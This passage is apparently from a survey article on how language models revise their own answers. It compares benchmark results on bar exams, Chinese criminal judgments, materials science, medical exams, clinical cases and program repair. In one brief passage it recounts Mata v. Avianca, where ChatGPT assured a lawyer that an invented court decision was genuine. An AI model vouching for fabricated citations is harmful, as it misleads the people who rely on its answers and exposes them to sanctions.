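Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, tested unaided revision on a different kind of legal task. Shin used only the multiple-choice part of the exam, which also has an essay part. In many of the multiple-choice questions, the candidate must judge several legal statements and give all the verdicts as one answer, such as "211". A candidate who gets one verdict wrong can lose most or all of the points.

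Shin trained GPT-4.1 on exam questions from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on the 2024 exam. After the model answered a question, Shin gave it the question again with its answer and instructed it to act as the final reviewer, change the answer only if it was clearly wrong, and output only the final numbers. The model had no legal texts to consult and no feedback on whether it was right.

The best result was 96 points out of 175, above the pass mark of 93. But this was the highest of three runs, and most of the improvement came from training. The table shows the average scores.

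| Version of GPT-4.1 | Without self-verification | With self-verification | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with five sample questions | 68.3 | 76.3 | +8.0 |
| Trained on separate true-or-false statements | 64.0 | 80.7 | +16.7 |
| Trained on questions in the exam's own format | 92.3 | 94.7 | +2.4 |

Training in the exam's format added 24 points, ten times as much as self-verification added afterwards. Without self-verification, the trained model's three runs averaged 92.3, with a low of 91 and a high of 93, so two of them must have scored 93. With self-verification, all three scored above 93. The exam also requires at least 40% in each subject, and the trained model's average in constitutional law was only just over that minimum before verification. Despite the paper's title, self-verification alone was far from enough to pass, since the untrained model reached only 76.3 with it.

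The untrained model and the one trained in the exam's format gained about the same number of fully correct answers. The accuracy figures fit a gain of two each on a test of 77 questions. But the untrained model's score rose much more, presumably because it also earned more partial credit.

In one question, the model trained in the exam's format had to judge five statements about forgery and counterfeiting. It first accepted a statement that someone who pays a shopkeeper with counterfeit money commits both fraud and the offence of using counterfeit currency. During verification it changed only that verdict, which was its only error, and its score rose from 2 points to 4. Some other corrections had less to do with law. For example, the model trained on separate statements first gave four digits for a question that had three statements, then gave three after verification and earned a point.

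These results show that revision can help in law even when the model can't add anything. The cautious prompt may be part of the reason, because it discourages the model from changing right answers. But Shin doesn't report how many wrong answers the model corrected and how many right ones it made wrong, and two extra correct answers are weak evidence of a general ability.

### When fixing is harder than finding

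In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how well models review other people's legal work. They took Chinese criminal judgments and planted errors in some, such as the wrong charge, a prison term outside the legal limits or a fine that was too high. Fourteen models had to decide whether a judgment contained an error, identify the type of error and correct it. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

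| Model | Detecting an error | Identifying its type | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0 | 94.8 | 74.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3 | 93.9 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 87.5 | 91.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 89.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 50.9 |

Twelve of the 14 models detected errors more accurately than they corrected them. The two exceptions were specialised legal models that did badly at both. This is the opposite of the pattern in RefineBench, where models made most of the necessary changes once they knew what was wrong.

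The two benchmarks make different steps easy. Detection in AR-Bench is a yes-or-no decision about a short judgment, so a model can get many cases right by guessing. The model also reviews someone else's text, which Tsui found models correct more easily than their own. On RefineBench, a model has to notice which of many possible points are missing from its own essay.

Correction is harder in AR-Bench than in RefineBench's guided refinement because the model gets less help. AR-Bench gives the model only the type of error, such as a wrong fine, and the model must work out the right amount itself. People can also do better than the models at these corrections. On a sample of 150 cases, human reviewers scored 70.1 and Qwen3-Max scored 53.8 on a measure that gives equal weight to each possible correction.

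AR-Bench also suggests that some omissions are hard to repair. For example, the facts might describe a man who sells drugs and keeps an illegal gun, while the judgment convicts him only of selling drugs. The reviewer has to notice the second offence and name the right charge. Models were good at replacing a wrong charge but had considerable difficulty when a charge was missing.

Bar essays may leave more room for uncertain points than court decisions do, since a court can't add a charge just because it might apply. A candidate can discuss a possible defence and conclude that it would probably fail, and a checklist may still give credit for raising it. If omissions are easy to repair in bar essays, the scoring may partly explain why.

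AR-Bench offers some support for the idea that a written structure helps. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max the facts and the faulty judgment, and it corrected 86.3% of the errors. When they added the court's reasoning, altered to match the faulty judgment, accuracy rose to 95.5%. The reasoning sets out the sentencing factors and the relevant provisions, so the model can compare each step with the facts. Adding the text of the laws that the faulty judgment cited lowered accuracy slightly, to 94.1%.

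### Revision with laws, verifiers and other help

Legal AI systems often include a revision step, but many give the model information or feedback that it wouldn't have in self-refinement. The gains from those systems therefore can't be compared directly with Claude's gain on RefineBench.

*Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about Chinese business law. It searches 480 legal documents, selects five passages and writes an answer from them. In a reflection step, the model checks whether the answer relies only on those passages, agrees with them and includes their key points. If the answer fails this check, the system can search again or write a new answer.

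With Qwen3-max as the model, reflection raised the system's F1 score, which balances precision and completeness, from 65.8 to 69.3. The other two models gained almost four points each. The share of questions for which Qwen3-max's system found the right passage also rose, from 78.0% to 86.3%, so some of the improvement came from finding better material. The researchers don't report how much came from improving answers based on the same passages.

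Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained *Unilaw-R1*, a small model for Chinese legal exam questions, with rewards for choosing the right answer, using the right format and reasoning in a legally valid way. A program can easily check the first two, but another language model had to judge the legal reasoning. All the training questions were still multiple choice, which illustrates how hard it is to reward legal essays in the same way.

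Unilaw-R1 writes ten solutions to each question. A separate model, Qwen2.5-7B, scores their steps, explains the faults and rewrites the weak solutions. A third model picks the best ten from the old and new versions, and the system chooses its answer by a vote among them. On 800 questions, voting without revision got 45.7% right. One round of revision raised this to 50.5%, or about 38 more correct answers, while two more rounds added only 0.5 percentage points.

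Some of that gain may come from the third model's selection. Choosing the ten best of 20 fresh solutions before voting might also have raised the score, but Cai and colleagues did not test this. In a setup closer to self-refinement, Qwen2.5-7B wrote, assessed and revised the solutions, although the third model still helped select them. One round then raised the score only from 34.6% to 35.6%, about eight more correct answers.

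Nearly all of Unilaw-R1's extra correct answers were on questions with a single right option. On questions where the model had to find every right option, the share of fully correct answers rose by 0.3 points. Its F1 score on these questions rose by 5.3 points, so its answers came closer to complete, but few more became fully correct. If missing items were generally easy to add, we would expect more complete answers here. But extra options can make an answer wrong, which is less of a risk in an essay.

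*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses more outside help to predict whether Hong Kong courts supported a claim. The system first identifies the points in dispute, then reasons through them in steps. A trained verifier scores each step, and when a score is too low, the system identifies the type of error and chooses a way to correct it. It looks up statutes and earlier cases if a legal principle was misapplied, and runs a small program to redo the calculation if the amount of compensation is wrong.

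The full system predicted 80.3% of decisions correctly, compared with 74.5% without verification and correction. Accuracy was 78.1% when an ordinary prompt to a language model replaced the trained verifier and the system could still look up the law, so much of the gain didn't depend on special training. Generating ten predictions and using a legal verifier to choose among them gave 76.8%, which suggests that correcting the steps added something beyond more attempts.

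| System | Help during revision | Score without revision | Score with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 trained by Shin | None | 92.3 of 175 points | 94.7 of 175 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tested by Cai and colleagues | A separate model selects solutions | 34.6% | 35.6% |
| Unilaw-R1, by Cai and colleagues | Separate models revise and select solutions | 45.7% | 50.5% |
| Legal-DC with Qwen3-max, by Li and colleagues | Legal passages and further searches | F1 of 65.8 | F1 of 69.3 |
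| LegalReasoner, by Shi and colleagues | Trained verifier, legal searches and calculations | 74.5% | 80.3% |

The scores use different scales, but the two systems with the least help also provide the weakest evidence of improvement. LegalReasoner's accuracy fell by 10.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 4.3 points without the step that identifies the disputes. This fits the idea that structure helps a model notice what it needs to address. But LegalReasoner uses the structure while writing its first answer, so the result doesn't show that models use it when they revise.

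### Wrong law and invented citations

Revision can make a legal essay more complete and less accurate at the same time. A model might add a missing defence but state the rule incorrectly, or support it with a case that doesn't exist. If the checklist only requires the essay to discuss the defence, the revised version can still score higher.

Asking the model whether its citations are real may not help. In the 2023 American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had supplied was genuine. ChatGPT said it was, but the decision was invented, and the court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting false cases. More recent systems also make legal errors that sound convincing. When Legal-DC's search missed the right provision, the models could still write a fluent answer based on irrelevant passages. In the Polish exam study, GPT-4o gave high marks for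 legal provisions to judgments that the official committee had given zero.

These studies didn't measure how often revision introduces a false citation, and RefineBench's scores can't reveal it either.

PRBench deals with this problem by taking points away. Experts wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for each question and gave each one a weight from −10 to 10, excluding zero. Positive criteria describe things a good answer should include. Negative criteria describe faults, from minor irrelevance to errors that make the answer invalid, harmful or unethical. The score for one answer is:

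score = total weight of all criteria the answer meets ÷ total weight of the positive criteria

Suppose the positive criteria add up to 100 points and an answer earns 60, for a score of 0.60. During revision, the model adds a relevant defence that earns 5 points and a false statement that loses 8. The score falls to 0.57. If the checklist included the defence but not the false statement, the score would rise instead.

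One PRBench question is about a New Hampshire man charged with wiretapping for filming a police officer from his driveway. An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 decision about the right to record the police. It loses points for legal accuracy if it mentions a case called *State v. Gerring*. A model that adds several cases because one might be relevant could therefore lower its score. Longer answers did not reliably score higher on PRBench, and three of the models wrote nearly twice as much as the highest-scoring ones.

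Negative criteria work only if the experts anticipate the mistake. The experts can list a misleading case that models often cite, but not every case that a model might invent. Finding invented cases requires a general check that each cited case exists and supports the claim.

Web search makes such checks possible, but it did not help every model on PRBench's hard legal questions. In a single run, it raised o3's score from 0.352 to 0.398 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.297 to 0.255. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to models relying too heavily on outside sources instead of writing a coherent answer.

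PRBench also compared machine graders with experts on 101 tasks. GPT-4.1, RefineBench's evaluator, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (macro-F1 of 0.802 versus 0.813). The sample combined law and finance, so agreement on legal criteria alone may differ. Still, the result makes it less likely that GPT-4.1 is unable to apply narrow legal criteria. Errors that RefineBench's checklists don't mention may be a greater risk to its law results.

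Akyürek and colleagues have published PRBench's questions and criteria, including 500 legal tasks. Researchers could give models RefineBench's revision message on these tasks and score the first and final answers with PRBench's criteria. If Claude still gained in law after losing points for false and irrelevant statements, that would be much better evidence that its revisions improve legal work. If the gain disappeared, the models were probably adding new faults along with relevant points.

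## Science, engineering and medicine

Scientific answers go wrong in different ways. A physics derivation may contain a faulty step, which a model can find by working through the derivation again. The question of which metal the enzyme carbonic anhydrase contains has a one-word answer, zinc, so a model that answers magnesium has no working to check. A mistake in a program can be hard to notice in the code but obvious when someone runs it.

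Lee and colleagues combine these fields into one "STEM" group of 163 questions. The group's results ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.5, which corresponds to a net change of between two fewer and four more complete answers.

### Too few questions in each field

Even a gain of four complete answers could be due to chance. If no answers get worse, at least six must improve to reach the usual 5% significance level in McNemar's test (2 × ½<sup>6</sup> = 3.1%). The table shows how large a gain six answers would be in each field.

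| Field | Questions | Value of one question, in points of Pass | Smallest gain that could meet the 5% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 69 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Computer science and AI | 51 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| Chemistry | 18 | 5.6 | 33.3 |
| Engineering | 14 | 7.1 | 42.9 |
| Biology and medicine | 11 | 9.1 | 54.5 |
| All five | 163 | 0.6 | 3.7 |

A model would have to complete more than half of the biology and medicine questions during revision for its result to be distinguished from chance. None of the three leading models' results for the whole group can be distinguished from chance either.

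The questions also vary widely. In one chemistry question, the model identifies an unknown substance from clues such as how much carbon dioxide it gives off when it burns. In an engineering question, the model works out which signals two antennas transmit after a series of transformations. In a computer science question, the model estimates how long an interpreter for an invented programming language would take to run, so nobody runs the model's own code.

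On some of the checklists, a model could make an important correction without gaining a point. The chemistry checklist has eight items about interpreting the clues, but none requires the right final structure. The experts who checked the items approved all 95 for chemistry and 82 of 92 for engineering, which had the lowest approval rate.

### Missing facts and faulty steps

A textbook problem shows why some errors are easier to correct than others. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *MatSciBench*, include a question about how strong a steel spring must be to absorb a certain amount of energy without permanent damage. The formula is:

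strength = √(2 × energy per unit volume × stiffness)

An engineering question might ask for the yield strength of a material that can store 2.07 megapascals of elastic energy per unit volume and has a stiffness of 207 gigapascals. The correct answer is 926 megapascals, but a model that forgets to convert gigapascals to megapascals gets 29. It can find this mistake by checking the units, using only the information in the question.

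If the model leaves out the 2, it gets 655 megapascals. The units and arithmetic are both right, so checking them doesn't reveal the error. The model could still derive the formula again from the relationship between stress and stretching. But if the question hadn't given the stiffness of steel, and the model had never learned it, the model would have to look it up, because rereading wouldn't supply the number. A fact that the model has learned but failed to recall is an intermediate case, since the model may recognise the right value without being able to produce it.

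*MatSciBench* contains 1,340 materials science problems from ten college textbooks, with numbers or formulas as answers. Five models without reasoning training answered the questions, looked for faults in their answers and revised them. The revisions made 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right, a net loss of 2.1 points. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the cause was that the model had objected to something correct.

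Three of the five models got between 67% and 69% of the text-only questions right at first. If about two thirds of all the first answers were right, the models repaired roughly 14% of their wrong answers and spoiled 10% of their right ones. On that assumption, they lost accuracy despite the higher repair rate because they started with about twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also let the models write Python code and use its results. This consistently reduced numerical errors, and Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 70.2%. Gaps in knowledge of the field were another main cause of failure, and code doesn't fix those because the model still has to know which formula applies.

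### Very hard science questions

The science questions that Lee and colleagues print come from Humanity's Last Exam. Stav and colleagues also used this exam, but they tested its multiple-choice questions without separating the subjects, so their results include fields outside science. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models in the comparison between law and mathematics, rose from 34.2% to 35.4% after it revised its answers. These percentages are consistent with a test of 161 questions, on which the model corrected 17 wrong answers and changed 15 correct answers to wrong ones.

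DeepSeek V3.1 gained 6.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 7.0, although each lost more than half of its right answers. Both had few to lose, as did Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same questions. DeepSeek started at 13.5% and Flash Lite at 16.5%.

*Feedback Friction* tests models on GPQA, the set of hard science questions on which Tie and colleagues reported a large but uncertain gain. The models received outside feedback and revised only their wrong answers. Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% accuracy when it was told only that an answer was wrong, and 96.5% when a model with access to the solution explained the error.

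With four options per question, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would get every question right by its fourth attempt. With the simpler feedback, Maverick still missed about 14% of questions after up to ten more attempts, so it must have repeated rejected answers or failed to give usable ones.

### Revising answers to medical exams

*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three sets of questions. MedQA comes from US medical licensing exams, HeadQA from Spanish exams for medical specialists, and PubMedQA from abstracts of biomedical research papers.

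The model first reasoned step by step and chose an answer. It then received a second prompt to act as a critical reviewer and check the answer and reasoning for factual errors and logical flaws. If it found none, the process ended. Otherwise it wrote new reasoning and a new answer, then reviewed those, for up to ten rounds. It had no access to medical texts and no feedback on whether its answers were correct.

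| Questions | Model | First answer | After reflection | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273) | GPT-4o | 87.8% | 88.8% | About +13 |
| MedQA (1,273) | GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% | 76.0% | About +15 |
| HeadQA (244) | GPT-4o | 91.4% | 90.6% | −2 |
| HeadQA (244) | GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0 |
| PubMedQA (500) | GPT-4o | 70.8% | 69.0% | −9 |
| PubMedQA (500) | GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 69.6% | −10 |

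Across all 2,017 questions, GPT-4o finished with about two more correct answers than it started with, and GPT-4o-mini with about five more. Extra rounds didn't reliably help. Accuracy usually settled after a few, although GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA kept rising and falling.

Zhan and colleagues don't report how many answers the models corrected, left wrong or changed from right to wrong, but their other figures put limits on these numbers. GPT-4o first got 146 of the 500 PubMedQA questions wrong. It accepted more than 85% of its first answers on first review, so it challenged fewer than 75. Even if every answer it challenged was wrong, it accepted more than 70 of its 146 mistakes at that stage. Its total number of right answers fell by nine, so it changed at least nine right answers to wrong ones.

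The researchers suggest that MedQA scores improved because the cases require several steps of clinical reasoning, so reviewing an answer may reveal an overlooked detail. On PubMedQA, a model that has misinterpreted the evidence may interpret it the same way again. This explanation is plausible, but the differences are small and the researchers didn't test it. If it is right, having a way to check an answer isn't enough, since a model can repeat a misinterpretation as easily as a factual error.

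### Medical answers written out in full

Doctors often need a written plan rather than a choice from a list. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases written by doctors. Experts marked the answers against 184 criteria, each weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical).

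Claude met 41.7% of the critical criteria, and the other two models met 32.4%. All three met at least 80% of the trivial criteria, but there were only ten of these. All three models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria, but 33 of those came from a single case about a woman with severe asthma who was pregnant with twins. In the other four cases, all three missed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%. The researchers chose hard cases, keeping only those on which the models averaged below 60%.

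The models had one attempt at each case, so the results show which errors a revision would need to fix but not whether a model could fix them. Some errors resemble omissions in a bar exam essay. In one case, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against continuing fluid overload. The models missed this and relied on the original diagnosis of heart failure. A second reading might help, because the numbers were in the case notes.

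Other faults would be harder to fix by adding a paragraph. In the pregnancy case, the models rejected the blood-pressure drug labetalol outright because the patient had asthma. The doctors wanted them to weigh its benefits against the risk, so a good revision would have to replace that judgement. Another case involved a burst artery and a transfer to a distant hospital, and one critical criterion required the plan to rule out resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped on the way. A model that revises by adding more treatment could make that plan worse.

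Adding points may improve medical essays less than legal ones, even though both are long answers that experts can mark with a checklist. A doctor has to decide whether to give a drug, whereas a bar exam candidate can raise a doubtful defence without relying on it.

Researchers could directly test whether a model improves its own answer by sending RefineBench's revision message after the first answer and marking both versions against Ismail and colleagues' criteria. The ten trivial criteria carry only about 1% of the total weight, so a model couldn't raise its score much by adding minor details.

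### Repairing programs

Programming differs from the other fields because a computer can run the answer. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing their own Python and Java programs. The tasks came from four benchmarks that score programs by running them: HumanEval, MBPP+ and the introductory and competition levels of APPS.

The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed, and many programs never recovered. Of those, about 38% stayed exactly the same for ten attempts when the model saw only a critique, compared with about 49% when it also saw the full history of earlier revisions. The history didn't improve the recovery rate overall, and it lowered the rate on the competition problems by 7.5 percentage points.

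Whether a model repaired a failed program depended mainly on whether it could already solve the task. Each model first wrote five programs per task. A failed program was 36 times more likely to be repaired if at least one of the other four had passed. Many successful repairs may therefore be close to lucky second attempts at tasks the model would sometimes have solved anyway.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares ways for small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, to retry a programming task after a failed attempt. Writing a new program without seeing the failed one worked best for the two smaller sizes and about as well as any other method for the largest. Seeing their own failed program lowered the smaller models' success rates by 6 to 7 points. Real feedback from running the program had no detectable advantage over placebo feedback.

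Larger models may make better use of error messages. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models the errors from their failed programs and allowed up to five attempts. The models gained between 4.9 and 17.1 points on HumanEval and between 16.0 and 30.0 on a version of MBPP. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, while logic errors persisted. A crash usually comes with a line number, but a wrong output doesn't show which step caused it.

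A model can also stop revising a program once it passes its tests, just as it can stop revising a proof once Lean accepts it. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, removed this safeguard by repeatedly asking two small models to fix bugs in C++ contest programs, without test results or any record of earlier changes. They checked the revisions with hidden tests. The table shows the rates per revision for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at its least random setting.

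| Original program | Editing method | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One small edit at a time | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Correct | Rewriting the whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Incorrect | One small edit at a time | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | Rewriting the whole file | 10.1% | 7.3% |

The model kept reporting bugs in correct programs. Small edits did more damage than whole-file rewrites and more often led the model to make and reverse the same changes repeatedly. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole file makes it easier to keep the program consistent. Small additions may therefore not always be the safest form of revision, since changing one line can break a program that depends on it, whereas an essay can often absorb a new paragraph.

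The researchers also reduced the other model's tendency to edit by changing its internal activations. It then preserved every correct program but fixed none of the incorrect ones. Making a model more cautious can prevent damage without helping it find real faults.

### How law and mathematics compare with these fields

Programming and mathematics have excellent outside checks, such as test suites and Lean. A model revising alone on RefineBench has neither, so it may be unable to check an answer that a computer could. This may help explain why Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little in mathematics, even though systems that include a checker have improved a lot in that field.

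Medicine resembles law more closely, because both require knowing many facts and rules. On medical exams, revision changed scores by at most two points in either direction. On the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam, Shin's best model gained only about two fully correct answers. Neither result suggests that professional knowledge alone makes answers easy to improve.

Claude's large gain in law came on essays, so medical essays would be a better comparison than medical exams. If Claude improved its medical essays as much as its bar essays, the legal subject matter would be an unlikely cause of the gain. If it didn't, researchers would have more reason to study features specific to bar essays, such as their fixed structure.
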